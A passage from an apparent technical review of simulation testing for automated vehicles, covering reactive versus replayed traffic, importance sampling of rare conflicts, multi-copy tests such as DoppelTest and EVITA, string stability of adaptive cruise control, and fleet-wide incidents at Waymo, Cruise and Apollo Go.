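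The best available traffic still drives into the ego vehicle 14 times per 100 scenarios, in conflicts where a reasonable driver would have avoided the collision. The rate in ordinary tests should be lower, because the team chose these scenarios for their conflicts.

### Whose failure is it?

A collision in reactive traffic may be caused by the traffic model rather than the vehicle being tested. For this reason, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* keeps log replay for its tests.

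Several results show that the problem is large. PlanTF gained 13 points in nuPlan-R when only the traffic changed. In AETHER, replacing the traffic with a few IDM vehicles changed, about half the time, whether a run ended in a collision. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a comparable effect from the simulated camera images. They tested one planner in 54 runs in which another car cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood still facing the ego vehicle. They controlled the other car the same way throughout and changed only how the simulator drew it. The planner avoided a collision in 12 runs with an established method, which draws the car poorly from angles that the recording never showed, and in 34 with a more complete image of the same car.

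Log replay is open to the same objection, because a replayed car that drives into a slowing ego vehicle is also a faulty model of a driver. Replay is still a reasonable choice for the Goal-Oriented study. Its runs last only six seconds, and the two main versions of its model strayed equally far from the recorded path, so replay errors should affect both versions about equally.

Testers can also reduce the problem without giving up reactive traffic. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) separates collisions the ego vehicle could have avoided from those it could not, so that developers can concentrate on defects in the planner. Running the same starting situation with several traffic models would serve a similar purpose, since a failure that occurs with all of them is less likely to be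 caused by any one model. A tester can also put copies of the software under test in the other vehicles, but that only helps to predict how it would interact with vehicles running the same software.

Reactive traffic also makes it harder to produce a chosen situation. Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing*, argue that most traffic models are designed to drive independently without crashing, so a tester cannot guarantee, for example, a cut-in at a particular time gap. They built a driver model that tries to reach the tester's target while steering and braking like a real vehicle. It could carry out all 18 types of vehicle-to-vehicle conflict in an NHTSA catalogue, except for one variant, while fixed trajectories could effectively express only four. At a busy intersection, the simulated vehicles stayed within 1.24 m of the real ones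 on average.

### Traffic that hides the ego vehicle's mistakes

The opposite error is *masking*, in which simulated traffic avoids a crash that the ego vehicle would have caused among real drivers. In the IDM example, the ego vehicle pulls out 30 m in front of a faster car, which instantly brakes at 7.2 m/s². A driver who looked away for two seconds would close 20 m of the gap before reacting, and would then need to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a collision. An oracle that checks only for collisions passes the run and gives no sign that the outcome depended on the other driver's perfect attention.

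*Apollo World* reports some of the most direct measurements of how much the results change when other traffic makes room for the tested vehicle. Baidu ran its robotaxi software in recorded scenes, first with replayed traffic and then with traffic controlled by a learned model. In ordinary scenes, the share of runs without a collision rose from 92.3% to 98.9%. In a set of scenes where every run with replayed traffic ended in a collision, 93.7% of runs with the learned traffic had none.

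Per 10,000 ordinary scenes, collisions fell from 768 under replay to 106 with reactive traffic, and only about three of the 106 happened in scenes that had been collision-free under replay. Baidu describes the collisions that disappeared as repaired by the reactive traffic. That is fair where a replayed car had driven into a robotaxi that was merely travelling more slowly than the recorded car. But the traffic model was heavily penalised for collisions in training, so it would also have avoided some crashes that the robotaxi's own mistakes would have caused. The paper does not report which vehicle caused each collision, so the 662 fewer collisions are a mixture of corrected false rejections and masked errors, in unknown proportions.

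AETHER separated collisions by fault and found that the planners caused no fewer when traffic was reactive. This is some evidence against reactive traffic widely masking the planners' mistakes in that study, though the planners also had more time to make mistakes once the early rear-end crashes were gone.

The best evidence that ordinary reactive traffic is not enough comes from *WorldOcc* (2026), which tested Ego-MLP, a planner that cannot detect other vehicles, in three kinds of traffic. Ego-MLP scored 0.244 in recorded traffic and 0.241 in learned traffic that imitates ordinary drivers. In both, it beat OccWorld, a planner that does model its surroundings (0.193 and 0.191). In hostile traffic, Ego-MLP's score dropped to 0.065, while OccWorld's barely changed, at 0.184. Neither recorded nor ordinary reactive traffic had revealed that Ego-MLP could not detect other vehicles, so the problem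 lies partly in the scenes, where a vehicle can do fairly well without detecting others.

The tester also chooses how politely the other road users drive. In another of Baidu's tests, on recorded scenes with dense traffic, the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 2.1% when the other road users drove conservatively, 3.8% at the default setting and 15.6% when they drove aggressively. A single figure from reactive traffic therefore depends on that choice. Recording how hard the other vehicles had to brake would reveal many of the masked cases.

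The politeness of simulated drivers can also affect a vehicle trained among them. The Goal-Oriented study trained models among replayed vehicles, reactive vehicles or an even mixture of the two, and tested all of them against replay. When the model updated its plan once a second, it collided in 2.24% of runs after training among replayed vehicles, 2.10% after training among reactive ones and 2.00% after training on the mixture. These differences are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. In the last two seconds of a run, however, models trained among replayed vehicles did better than those trained among reactive ones. The paper suggests this is because simulated drivers become passive over time, while recorded ones remain assertive.

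### A few hostile vehicles, counted at their natural frequency

Making all the traffic aggressive would reveal more of the tested vehicle's mistakes, but the resulting crash rate would not apply to normal traffic. Feng and colleagues proposed a way to provoke rare conflicts and still estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

They began by building normal traffic from recordings of drivers in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Once a second, each simulated vehicle chooses one of 33 actions, which are a lane change to the left or right or one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking. It makes each choice with the probability that drivers in the same situation showed in the recordings. An ego vehicle could drive in this traffic for a very long time without a serious conflict, so Feng and colleagues raise the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments and correct for this afterwards. The method,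 called *importance sampling*, estimates the crash rate over n runs as

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × pᵢ/qᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the natural probability of the manoeuvres the simulator altered in that run, and qᵢ is their raised probability.

Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 runs, and the ego vehicle crashes in a tenth of those cases. A million runs of normal traffic would produce about 100 cut-ins and ten crashes, a rate of one in 100,000. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in every tenth run, 1,000 runs also produce about 100 cut-ins and ten crashes. Counting each crash as 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth, of a crash corrects for the more frequent cut-ins and gives the same estimate of one in 100,000 from a thousandth of the runs.

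The correction becomes unreliable if the simulator alters too much. A long drive among hundreds of vehicles involves so many choices that multiplying a ratio for each one would leave a few runs with almost all the weight. Feng and colleagues therefore alter only the vehicles that matter at critical moments and leave everyone else's behaviour natural. They justify this by noting that about 91.5% of US traffic deaths in 2018 happened in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

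A learning algorithm determines which manoeuvres would most challenge the ego vehicle. It is trained on a stand-in model of the vehicle, because the tester usually doesn't know how the real software will behave. A poor stand-in makes the search slower but does not bias the estimate, as long as every manoeuvre that could lead to a crash keeps some chance of being chosen. In simulated motorway driving, the method reached the same accuracy as testing in normal traffic, with several orders of magnitude less testing.

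The result can still only be as accurate as the natural probabilities. If drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as in the recordings, crashes from such cut-ins will be twice as frequent as estimated. Queiroz and colleagues point out that recordings rarely capture drivers' mistakes. A manoeuvre that never appears in the data has a natural probability of zero, so it contributes nothing to the estimate. The 2021 recordings covered only dry motorways in daylight, and the 31 acceleration rates went no lower than −4 m/s², so no car in this traffic could make an emergency stop ahead of the ego vehicle.

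In 2023 the group replaced its learning algorithm with dense reinforcement learning, which learns mainly from the moments that matter for safety. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts this method into an open-source simulator and reports that it speeds up the estimation of crash rates by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. TeraSim also adds the missing mistakes explicitly, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For a rear-end crash, the trigger might be a car less than 20 m ahead that is at least 5 m/s slower. The team can adjust the probabilities until the simulated crashes match real crash statistics. This makes the overall rate more believable, but matching human drivers' crashes doesn't guarantee that people would make the same mistakes around an automated vehicle.

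Others use hostile traffic mainly to find failures. *Dynasto* (2026) trains a single hostile car on a two-lane motorway and rewards it for causing crashes that count as valid under the paper's rules, which exclude crashes caused by absurd driving. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) scores planners in ordinary traffic and again with at most two hostile vehicles at a time. A planner that does well in the first test and badly in the second, as Ego-MLP did, has probably relied on other vehicles driving courteously. Neither score is a crash rate, because neither accounts for how often real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

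## What is found when every vehicle in the scene is under test?

A tester can do without a traffic model by letting the software under test drive every vehicle. In the notation used earlier, f stands for a vehicle together with its driving system. If two vehicles with states q₁ and q₂ both run that system, then

q₁(i+1) = f(q₁(i), q₂(i))

q₂(i+1) = f(q₂(i), q₁(i))

The tester chooses the starting states and destinations, and f determines the rest.

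A vehicle can avoid a scripted car but collide with a copy of itself, as in the example from Cavaleri and colleagues. In a simple case, two cars travelling at 10 m/s are each 30 m from the point where their paths cross. If one follows a script and holds its speed, the other only has to slow down and let it pass. If both run software that slows down to let the other pass, they slow down together and still arrive at the same moment. Two copies of the same deterministic software in mirror-image positions make mirror-image choices, so the conflict lasts until something breaks the symmetry, such as a priority rule or a small difference in timing.

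### Several copies of Apollo on one street

DoppelTest, the tool that Huai and colleagues published in 2023, runs several copies of Baidu's Apollo in the same scene. It works in five steps:

1. It reads a street map and finds which lanes cross, so that the traffic lights never show green to conflicting streams.
2. It creates test cases with two to five vehicles and sometimes pedestrians. Each vehicle gets a route and a start time, and each pedestrian gets a path, a start time and a walking speed. The test case also fixes the colours and timing of the traffic lights.
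3. It starts one copy of Apollo per vehicle and lets them all drive for 30 seconds.
4. It checks every vehicle against four oracles.
5. A genetic algorithm alters and recombines the most promising test cases, and the program runs the new ones.

DoppelTest reads each copy's own record of its position, heading and speed, draws a box around that position, and sends the box to all the other copies as if their sensors had detected it. The copies have no simulated cameras or laser scanners, so the test excludes sensing errors. Huai and colleagues focused on Apollo's planning software because an earlier study of 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware had found more in planning than in perception and prediction combined.

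A vehicle fails if it hits another road user while moving, crosses the stop line at a red light, crosses the line at a stop sign without stopping, or gets no response when it requests a route from its own software. The search favours test cases that bring road users close together, make their routes overlap, lead the copies to make many different decisions, and produce many violations.

In 240 hours of testing, DoppelTest produced 165 scenarios with a violation. Huai and colleagues reviewed them by hand and discarded 42, in which a pedestrian had walked into a slow-moving vehicle that had the right of way. They sorted the other 123 into eight types of bug.

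| What Apollo did wrong | Violations |
|---|---|
| Reacted too late when another road user changed direction | 41 |
| Rolled over the line at a stop sign at about 0.2 m/s | 33 |
| Found no new path when something moved slowly into its way | 19 |
| Predicted another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Used the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle and hit a vehicle on returning | 9 |
| Stopped on the line at a traffic light, then drove on through red | 5 |
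| Went ahead of a vehicle at a junction when it should have given way | 2 |
| Found no route although one existed | 2 |

Forty of the 123 violations involve stop signs, traffic lights or routing, and a vehicle could commit them on an empty road. The red-light bug, for example, occurs because Apollo checks for signals along a line that starts at the front of the vehicle. If the vehicle stops with its nose over the stop line, Apollo ignores the signal and drives on. A test of one vehicle with well-timed lights would also find this bug.

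The crash that best supports testing with several copies involves three cars. Car A pulls into the oncoming lane to pass car C, which is standing still. Car B approaches in that lane, so A stops astride the centre line to let it through. B's software treats A as a stationary obstacle and tries to go round it on the other side, but C is in the way, so B also stops astride the line. With B stopped, A starts moving back into its own lane again. By then C has set off and is moving at 10 m/s, and A hits it. A person writing a script would be unlikely to think of B's swerve, because it only makes sense as a response to A stopping.

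### Must some copy be at fault?

Huai and colleagues argue that if copies of the same software drive every vehicle, any violation must reveal a bug in that software. DoppelTest's documentation makes the same claim, that at least one copy is responsible for any violation. This would solve the problem of blame that makes so many crashes with scripted vehicles useless to developers. The argument depends on three assumptions:

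- Every vehicle starts in a state from which it can still drive safely.
- The traffic rules always settle who goes first.
- The software under test controls everyone in the scene.

DoppelTest itself breaks the third assumption, because its pedestrians follow fixed paths and ignore traffic. The 42 collisions involving these pedestrians made up a third of all the collisions it found. Running the same driving software in every car therefore solves the problem of false rejections only for crashes between cars.

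The first assumption depends on how the generator places the vehicles. Cavaleri and colleagues note that DoppelTest starts all its vehicles from rest, which rules out most starts that make a crash unavoidable. Their own generator, EVITA, can start vehicles at speed, so it checks that vehicles in the same lane are far enough apart to avoid a collision, but it does not check vehicles on converging roads. Suppose one copy is 5 m from a merge point at 10 m/s and another is 7.5 m from it at 13.9 m/s. Neither can stop in time. Even if the first accelerates at 2 m/s² and the second brakes at 6 m/s², they arrive only about 0.15 seconds apart. The first car moves less than 2 m in that time, so they collide unless one of them can steer clear, and we learn nothing about the software from the crash. Li and colleagues therefore count a failure against an autopilot only if a safe way out existed.

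The second assumption fails when vehicles wait for each other. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for deadlocks, in which each vehicle in a group stands still because another one blocks it. It draws an arrow from every stopped vehicle to any vehicle whose predicted path conflicts with its own, and reports a deadlock if the arrows form a closed loop. In one motorway merge, a vehicle slowed to join behind another, which slowed at the same time to avoid it, and neither went first.

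No vehicle has crashed or run a light in such a scene, so none of DoppelTest's four oracles would report it. It is also hard to say which copy of the software was wrong, since giving way is usually the safe choice and the fault lies in how the copies interact.

Cheng and colleagues tested two systems in simulation, each in four road layouts. Roach is a learned driving program, and OpenCDA is a modular system whose vehicles can exchange messages. After reviewing the recordings, the team confirmed an average of 46.4 deadlocks per round of tests with Roach and 48.2 with OpenCDA. DoppelTest's search, which does not aim for deadlocks, found 5.0 and 29.2, respectively. OpenCDA's vehicles blocked each other even though they could communicate. The team suggests that OpenCDA's fixed rules for cooperation are sensitive to the order in which the vehicles make their decisions.

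Engineers may not consider this urgent. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) presented 17 research methods to 21 practitioners at an established carmaker. The practitioners judged deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, though they thought testing for them might matter more where many automated vehicles share the road. They were more interested in a method that coordinates several surrounding vehicles to put a single ego vehicle at risk, because it fitted their move from static to reactive traffic.

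Huai and colleagues also used a broad standard of blame, holding a copy responsible if it made a "sub-optimal decision" that directly caused the violation. With hindsight, almost any crash between two cars contains a decision that could have been better, so this standard makes the claim nearly true by definition. That matters little to a developer looking for bugs. A and B run the same code, so a change to either one's behaviour could prevent the three-car crash, whichever of them caused it. It matters more to someone who wants to know how the software would do among human drivers, because the crash needed two vehicles that hesitated in the same way.

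### Searching for interactions

*Generation of Critical Interactive Scenarios for Trajectory Planning* (Gambi, Ničković and Arcaini, 2025) presents TIAV, a scenario generator for motorways and suburban roads. TIAV also places several automated vehicles in one scene, and its genetic algorithm has one objective, to make the scene as dangerous as possible. It caused significantly more failures than random generation did. These included collisions and disengagements, in which the software gives up control of the vehicle. All three researchers also worked on EVITA, which Cavaleri and colleagues published in July 2026.

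EVITA searches for many different interactions between vehicles, on the theory that this will also uncover many different crashes. It records an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path and another object in the scene is the likely cause.

Detecting a change of plan is easy with Apollo, whose planning software sends a message when it replans. The other system that Cavaleri and colleagues tested, an open-source motion planner called FrenetiX, computes a new path every tenth of a second even if nothing has changed. EVITA therefore compares each new path with the previous one by adding up the distances between them:

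D = Σ ‖p_new(t) − p_old(t)‖

Here p_new(t) and p_old(t) are the positions in the two plans at future moment t, and the sum covers every moment that appears in both. If the new plan runs half a metre to the left of the old one at all 20 shared moments, D is 10 m. EVITA counts the vehicle as having replanned if D exceeds a threshold.

EVITA then looks for a cause. Apollo attaches a reason to its decisions, such as a particular vehicle or a traffic light. For FrenetiX, EVITA only checks whether another vehicle was close by, so a vehicle that changes lanes to follow its route could count as interacting with one that happens to be near. Cavaleri and colleagues accepted such errors to keep the search fast, and judged their effect negligible after inspecting a sample.

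EVITA's genetic algorithm has three goals:

- It maximises the number of interactions in a scenario.
- It maximises the difference from earlier scenarios. EVITA sorts interactions by whether the new plan puts the vehicle further ahead, further back, to the left, to the right or diagonally, and compares the counts.
- It minimises the number of vehicles, which makes a failure easier to understand.

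The team ran EVITA and DoppelTest ten times each on six road networks. FrenetiX drove on five of them, which reproduce suburban roads in Asia and Europe and three stretches of a US motorway. Apollo drove on the sixth, the street in Sunnyvale, California, that Huai and colleagues had used. The team adapted DoppelTest to work with FrenetiX, which it did not originally support.

With FrenetiX, EVITA produced more interactions and more distinct types of collision than DoppelTest on every network. It also produced more collisions in total, except on the European road, where the difference was not significant. EVITA's scenarios mostly had two to four vehicles, and DoppelTest's mostly five to eight. With Apollo, EVITA no longer produced more interactions, but a difference in collisions remained.

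| On the Sunnyvale street, with Apollo | EVITA | DoppelTest |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 53 | 30 |
| Distinct types of collision | 14 | 4 |
| Number of interactions | Similar | Similar |
| Variety of interactions | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions. The Apollo results do not fit this, because DoppelTest had slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but far fewer types of collision. EVITA's advantage there may come from something else, such as its simpler scenes.

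The 14 types also do not correspond to 14 bugs, because EVITA classifies a collision by the part of the vehicle that was hit, the angle, and the relative speed in bands of 10 km/h, which gives 968 possible types. The same mistake can count as two types if it causes one impact at 19 km/h and another at 21 km/h. For Apollo, the paper reports the collision counts without a significance test and does not specify whether they are totals or averages over the ten runs.

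### What would tests of one vehicle have missed?

The introduction to the EVITA paper argues that single-vehicle tests miss crashes caused by vehicles reacting to each other. Its experiments cannot measure how many, because both generators put several copies of the vehicle under test in every scene. Huai and colleagues compared DoppelTest with a generator that tests one vehicle. DoppelTest found 123 violations and the other generator found none. But that generator was the crude one described earlier, and tests by Lu and colleagues showed that better single-vehicle generators do not fail so completely.

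Their own tool, DynNPC, found some of the same kinds of error as DoppelTest while testing only one copy of Apollo. The crash with the slowly turning car, described earlier, resembles the 19 DoppelTest violations in which something moved slowly into Apollo's path. In another of DynNPC's 20 recurring patterns of failure, the ego vehicle and a simulated car moved into the same lane at the same time and collided. The two studies used different versions of Apollo and sorted failures differently, so their totals are not comparable. Still, at least some of Apollo's mistakes in dealing with other vehicles appear without a second copy in the scene.

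Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran several generators on the same version of Apollo for the same length of time. AV-Fuzzer and the team's own tool, Causal-Fuzzer, test one vehicle among scripted cars. The table gives the average number of failures in two ten-hour runs, where a failure is a collision or not reaching the destination.

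| Situation | AV-Fuzzer | DoppelTest | Causal-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 39.5 | 77.0 | 110.0 |
| Changing lanes | 34.5 | 55.0 | 67.0 |
| Driving straight through an intersection without lights | 53.0 | 10.0 | 148.5 |
| Turning left at an intersection without lights | 18.5 | 27.5 | 68.0 |
| Average | 36.4 | 42.4 | 98.4 |
| Average number of distinct kinds of failure | 6.8 | 5.5 | 12.9 |

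DoppelTest found more failures than AV-Fuzzer in three of the four situations, but slightly fewer distinct kinds on average. It did worst at the intersection where vehicles drove straight across each other's paths, although one would expect interactions to matter there. These results come from only two runs, and Tang and colleagues did not sort the failures by fault. Since other vehicles cause most of AV-Fuzzer's crashes, DoppelTest's lead in failures caused by Apollo is probably larger than its lead in the table. The same caution applies to Causal-Fuzzer's high totals.

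A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give both methods the same starting states and computing time, sort the failures by underlying bug, and count the bugs that only one method found.

It would also need to distinguish missed crashes that scripts cannot represent from those that nobody thought to script. A tester can turn any crash between two copies into a test of one vehicle by recording the second copy's path and playing it back as a script. If the software is deterministic, the first copy receives the same inputs and crashes in the same way. Scripts can therefore represent these crashes, but running several copies finds ones that nobody would have thought to script.

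Such a script goes out of date when the software changes. Suppose a developer fixes the three-car crash by making Apollo wait longer before it returns to its lane. Replaying the old paths of B and C would confirm that A now avoids C. But B and C might also move differently with the new version, so checking whether the fix works when every vehicle has it requires a new run with all three copies.

### Identical cars with perfect sight

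In these experiments, all the vehicles under test in a scene run the same software, which can exaggerate problems. If a program waits two seconds at an unclear crossing, two copies that stop together will keep setting off together, whereas a car from another manufacturer might wait three seconds and avoid the conflict. Using the same software can also hide problems, because two copies that share a habit, such as leaving small gaps when merging, may interact smoothly where a different driver would brake in alarm. Cavaleri and colleagues present their work as a step towards testing vehicles from different manufacturers, but their experiments never mix Apollo with FrenetiX.

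DoppelTest also sends every copy the exact positions of all the others, so a copy can respond to a car that a lorry would hide on a real road. EVITA and the tests by Cheng and colleagues rely on exact positions too. A crash in these tests is therefore good evidence of a planning error, but a test without a crash does not establish that the vehicles would have detected each other in time.

Running several complete driving systems in one simulator takes a lot of computing power and has rarely been done. *DMAVA* (2026), which presents a distributed simulation for several vehicles running Autoware, found only one earlier public demonstration with that software, which had two vehicles.

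No people drive in these scenes either, so neither a crash nor a smooth encounter between two copies of the software establishes how it would handle a human driver in the same place. The results apply most directly to roads where one company's vehicles often meet. Even there, the tests cover only a few vehicles for less than a minute, so failures that build up across a fleet or along a column of traffic need other tests.

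The search gets harder quickly as vehicles are added. If each of N vehicles can choose among M manoeuvres, there are M^N combinations. (Cheng and colleagues make the same point but misprint the formula as N^M.) Suppose each vehicle has 500 options, made up of ten starting positions, five destinations and ten start times. Swapping options between two identical copies doesn't change the scenario, so the table counts each set of different options once. The table uses DoppelTest's average of 47.5 seconds per scenario.

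| Vehicles | Different test cases | Time to run them one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 6.6 hours |
| 2 | 124,750 | 69 days |
| 3 | 20.7 million | 31 years |
| 5 | 255 billion | 384,000 years |

Traffic lights and pedestrians would multiply these numbers. Genetic algorithms find failures without running every possible scenario, but a search that stops finding crashes after a day has covered only a minute fraction of them.

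The growth may matter less than the table suggests if most bugs need only two vehicles. Huai and colleagues report that two copies are enough to produce all eight of their bug types, although the three-car crash needed three. EVITA favors small scenes on a similar assumption, but it still generated many scenes with seven or eight vehicles on the two suburban roads. Cavaleri and colleagues attribute this to the number of vehicles needed for varied interactions on complex roads. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes a way to avoid the growth altogether, arguing that testers can examine one vehicle at a time if traffic rules make each vehicle responsible only for its own space on the road.

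## Which failures appear only in traffic or across a fleet?

A car can respond safely to everything in front of it and still make the traffic behind it worse. A mistake that is a nuisance when one car makes it can become an emergency when a hundred identical cars make it on the same evening. Short tests of one vehicle seldom reveal either problem, either because one vehicle cannot produce the failure or because the test oracle does not check for it.

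### A dip in speed that grows from car to car

When a car slows slightly on a busy motorway, the car behind it slows too, and so does the next. A column of cars is *string stable* if each follower's dip in speed is no larger than that of the car ahead. In an unstable column, a small dip grows as it travels back from car to car.

If the lead car's speed dips by d₀ and each follower multiplies the dip by r, the nth follower's dip is

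dₙ = d₀ × rⁿ

Suppose the lead car slows by 1 m/s and each following car slows by 10% more than the car ahead of it. The first follower slows by 1.1 m/s, which its passengers would hardly notice. The tenth slows by 2.6 m/s and the twentieth by 6.7 m/s. In traffic moving at 50 km/h, the 28th follower would have to stop. A test with one ego vehicle behind a scripted lead car covers only the first follower's response, and the vehicle passes the test easily.

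The best evidence that this happens in real products comes from adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance system that holds a chosen speed and slows to keep its distance from the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, one car followed a lead car through planned speed changes. The team fitted a mathematical model to each car's responses and found all seven string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances the driver could select.

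They then put seven identical cars behind a lead car travelling at 50 mph, with cruise control at its closest setting. The lead car slowed to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, so the system switched off and the driver took over. The dip grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average of about 23% per car. In a simulation using the model fitted to the two-car tests, the dip also grew, but the last car slowed only to about 33 mph and its cruise control stayed on.

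The fitted numbers help explain why the slowdown grows. This car's target gap is 0.82 seconds behind the car ahead, and it detects changes about 0.95 seconds late. If the lead car slows by 2.7 m/s (6 mph), a follower that copied its braking perfectly, 0.95 seconds late, would lose 2.6 m of its gap. Its target gap at the lower speed is only 2.2 m shorter. To recover the difference, it has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while, so the next car has to respond to a larger drop in speed.

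Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give the general condition for a column of identical cars. Near a steady speed, a follower's acceleration is approximately

a × (change in gap) + b × (change in its own speed) + c × (change in the speed of the car ahead)

The follower settles back to its proper distance behind a car at constant speed if a is positive and b is negative. For string stability, it also needs

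b² − c² ≥ 2a

For the car in the column test, a is 0.052, b is −0.381 and c is 0.338. The left side is 0.031 and the right side is 0.104, so the car meets the first condition but fails the second, even before allowing for its delay. If it responded just as strongly, it would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to meet the second condition.

In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that a 2015 electric car's cruise control was string unstable, meaning disturbances could grow along a column of cars, but could still damp some of them in columns of moderate length. A tester therefore has to try speed dips of different depths and durations.

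### Other columns, with and without human drivers

The table adds other column tests described by Korbmacher and colleagues and in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022). The years are publication years.

| Test | Cars | What the column met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Four on cruise control | Set changes of speed | Speed variations grew |
| Public motorway, 2019 | Seven with cruise control and lane centring | Ordinary traffic, over almost 500 km | Columns longer than three or four cars were too unstable, with a risk of collision |
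| Gunter and colleagues, 2019 | A lead car and seven identical cars | One 6 mph dip | Dip grew to 25 mph |
| AstaZero track, Sweden, 2020 | Five, from four manufacturers | Set speeds with disturbances | Disturbances grew, and cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond |
| Public motorway, 2020 | Three on cruise control between two human drivers | Ordinary traffic | Stability and energy use both got worse |
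| ZalaZONE track, Hungary, 2021 | A lead car and ten on cruise control | Speeds of 30 to 60 km/h with disturbances | Disturbances grew |

The Swedish result came from cars made by different manufacturers, so a disturbance can grow even when the cars don't run identical software, as long as most of them respond too late for the gap they keep.

It is less clear whether human drivers do better. In *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020), a five-car column amplified the lead car's dip in speed with cruise control on, but human drivers anticipated the change and absorbed it. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, report that 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, China, also damped disturbances, while a simulated column with cruise control produced six waves of slow traffic. They argue that variability in human driving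 prevents small errors from lining up, whereas identical controllers synchronise them. However, they only simulated the automated column, and other experiments with human drivers had the opposite result. In a 2008 experiment, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

Most of this evidence concerns cruise control, which handles only speed and distance. An automated driving system can look further ahead, and its developer can tune it for smooth traffic. In one experiment on a circular track with 21 cars, a single automated car that kept a long gap calmed the stop-and-go waves. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, provide evidence closer to driverless cars by fitting the intelligent driver model to recordings of automated vehicles. In most of the conditions they tested, automated vehicles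 were more prone than human drivers to amplify slow disturbances from the vehicle ahead, and bunching automated vehicles together made the disturbances grow more. The same vehicles also raised the road's capacity at medium and high speeds, so a benchmark that measured only throughput could favour a fleet that makes jams more severe.

A scripted test of one vehicle can find string instability. The lead car's driver has little reason to respond to the car behind, so it is realistic to script a lead car that ignores the ego vehicle. The tester divides the ego vehicle's speed dip by the lead car's, and a ratio above 1 is a failure even if the cars never came close to colliding. Finding out how large the dips become still requires a real column of cars, because the two-car tests understated them and could not show the cruise control switching off. An oracle that checks only for collisions would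 miss the problem in both the two-car and eight-car tests.

### The same mistake twice in a few minutes

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the mismatch between the directions of the two trucks led the cars' software to predict the pickup's movement wrongly. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 20 December and 12 January, then filed a recall covering 444 vehicles (Shepardson, *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*, 2024).

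One vehicle is enough to reproduce this fault. A tester could script a pickup moving backwards at that angle, on a track or in simulation, and the tow truck would not need to react to anything. The hard part is thinking of the scenario beforehand. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes two more recent problems. Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Both situations are also easy to stage with one ego vehicle but hard to think of beforehand.

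Shared software changes how crashes are distributed. Suppose ten cars pass each badly towed truck. If each human driver independently has a one in ten chance of hitting it, most trucks are hit by zero, one or two cars. If all ten cars instead run the same software, which misreads one such truck in ten, then nine trucks are not hit and all ten cars are liable to hit the tenth. Both cases average one crash per truck, so a test that estimates only the average does not distinguish them.

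After one car crashes, the operator can keep others in the fleet from crashing too, which is difficult with human drivers. Testing this requires a separate drill in which one car reports a collision and the tester measures how long the others take to receive a warning or avoid the street. In Phoenix, the few minutes between the crashes were not enough to prevent the next one.

### Cars that stop when they lose contact

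On the night of 28 June 2022, robotaxis operated by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, stopped in the streets of San Francisco. Nearly 60 stopped over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages obtained by Wired and cited by SFist (2022). The AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports, includes an eyewitness account of as many as 20 standing at one corner for about two hours. Cruise had also lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes on 18 May, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise Server Crash Causes Self-Driving Car Blockades On San Francisco Streets*.

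Something similar happened on a larger scale in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were involved, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, puts the number at 80 to 100 and attributes the stoppage to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which made them stop where they were. That explanation may be right, but Baidu had not published the cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that a limited service had resumed in August.

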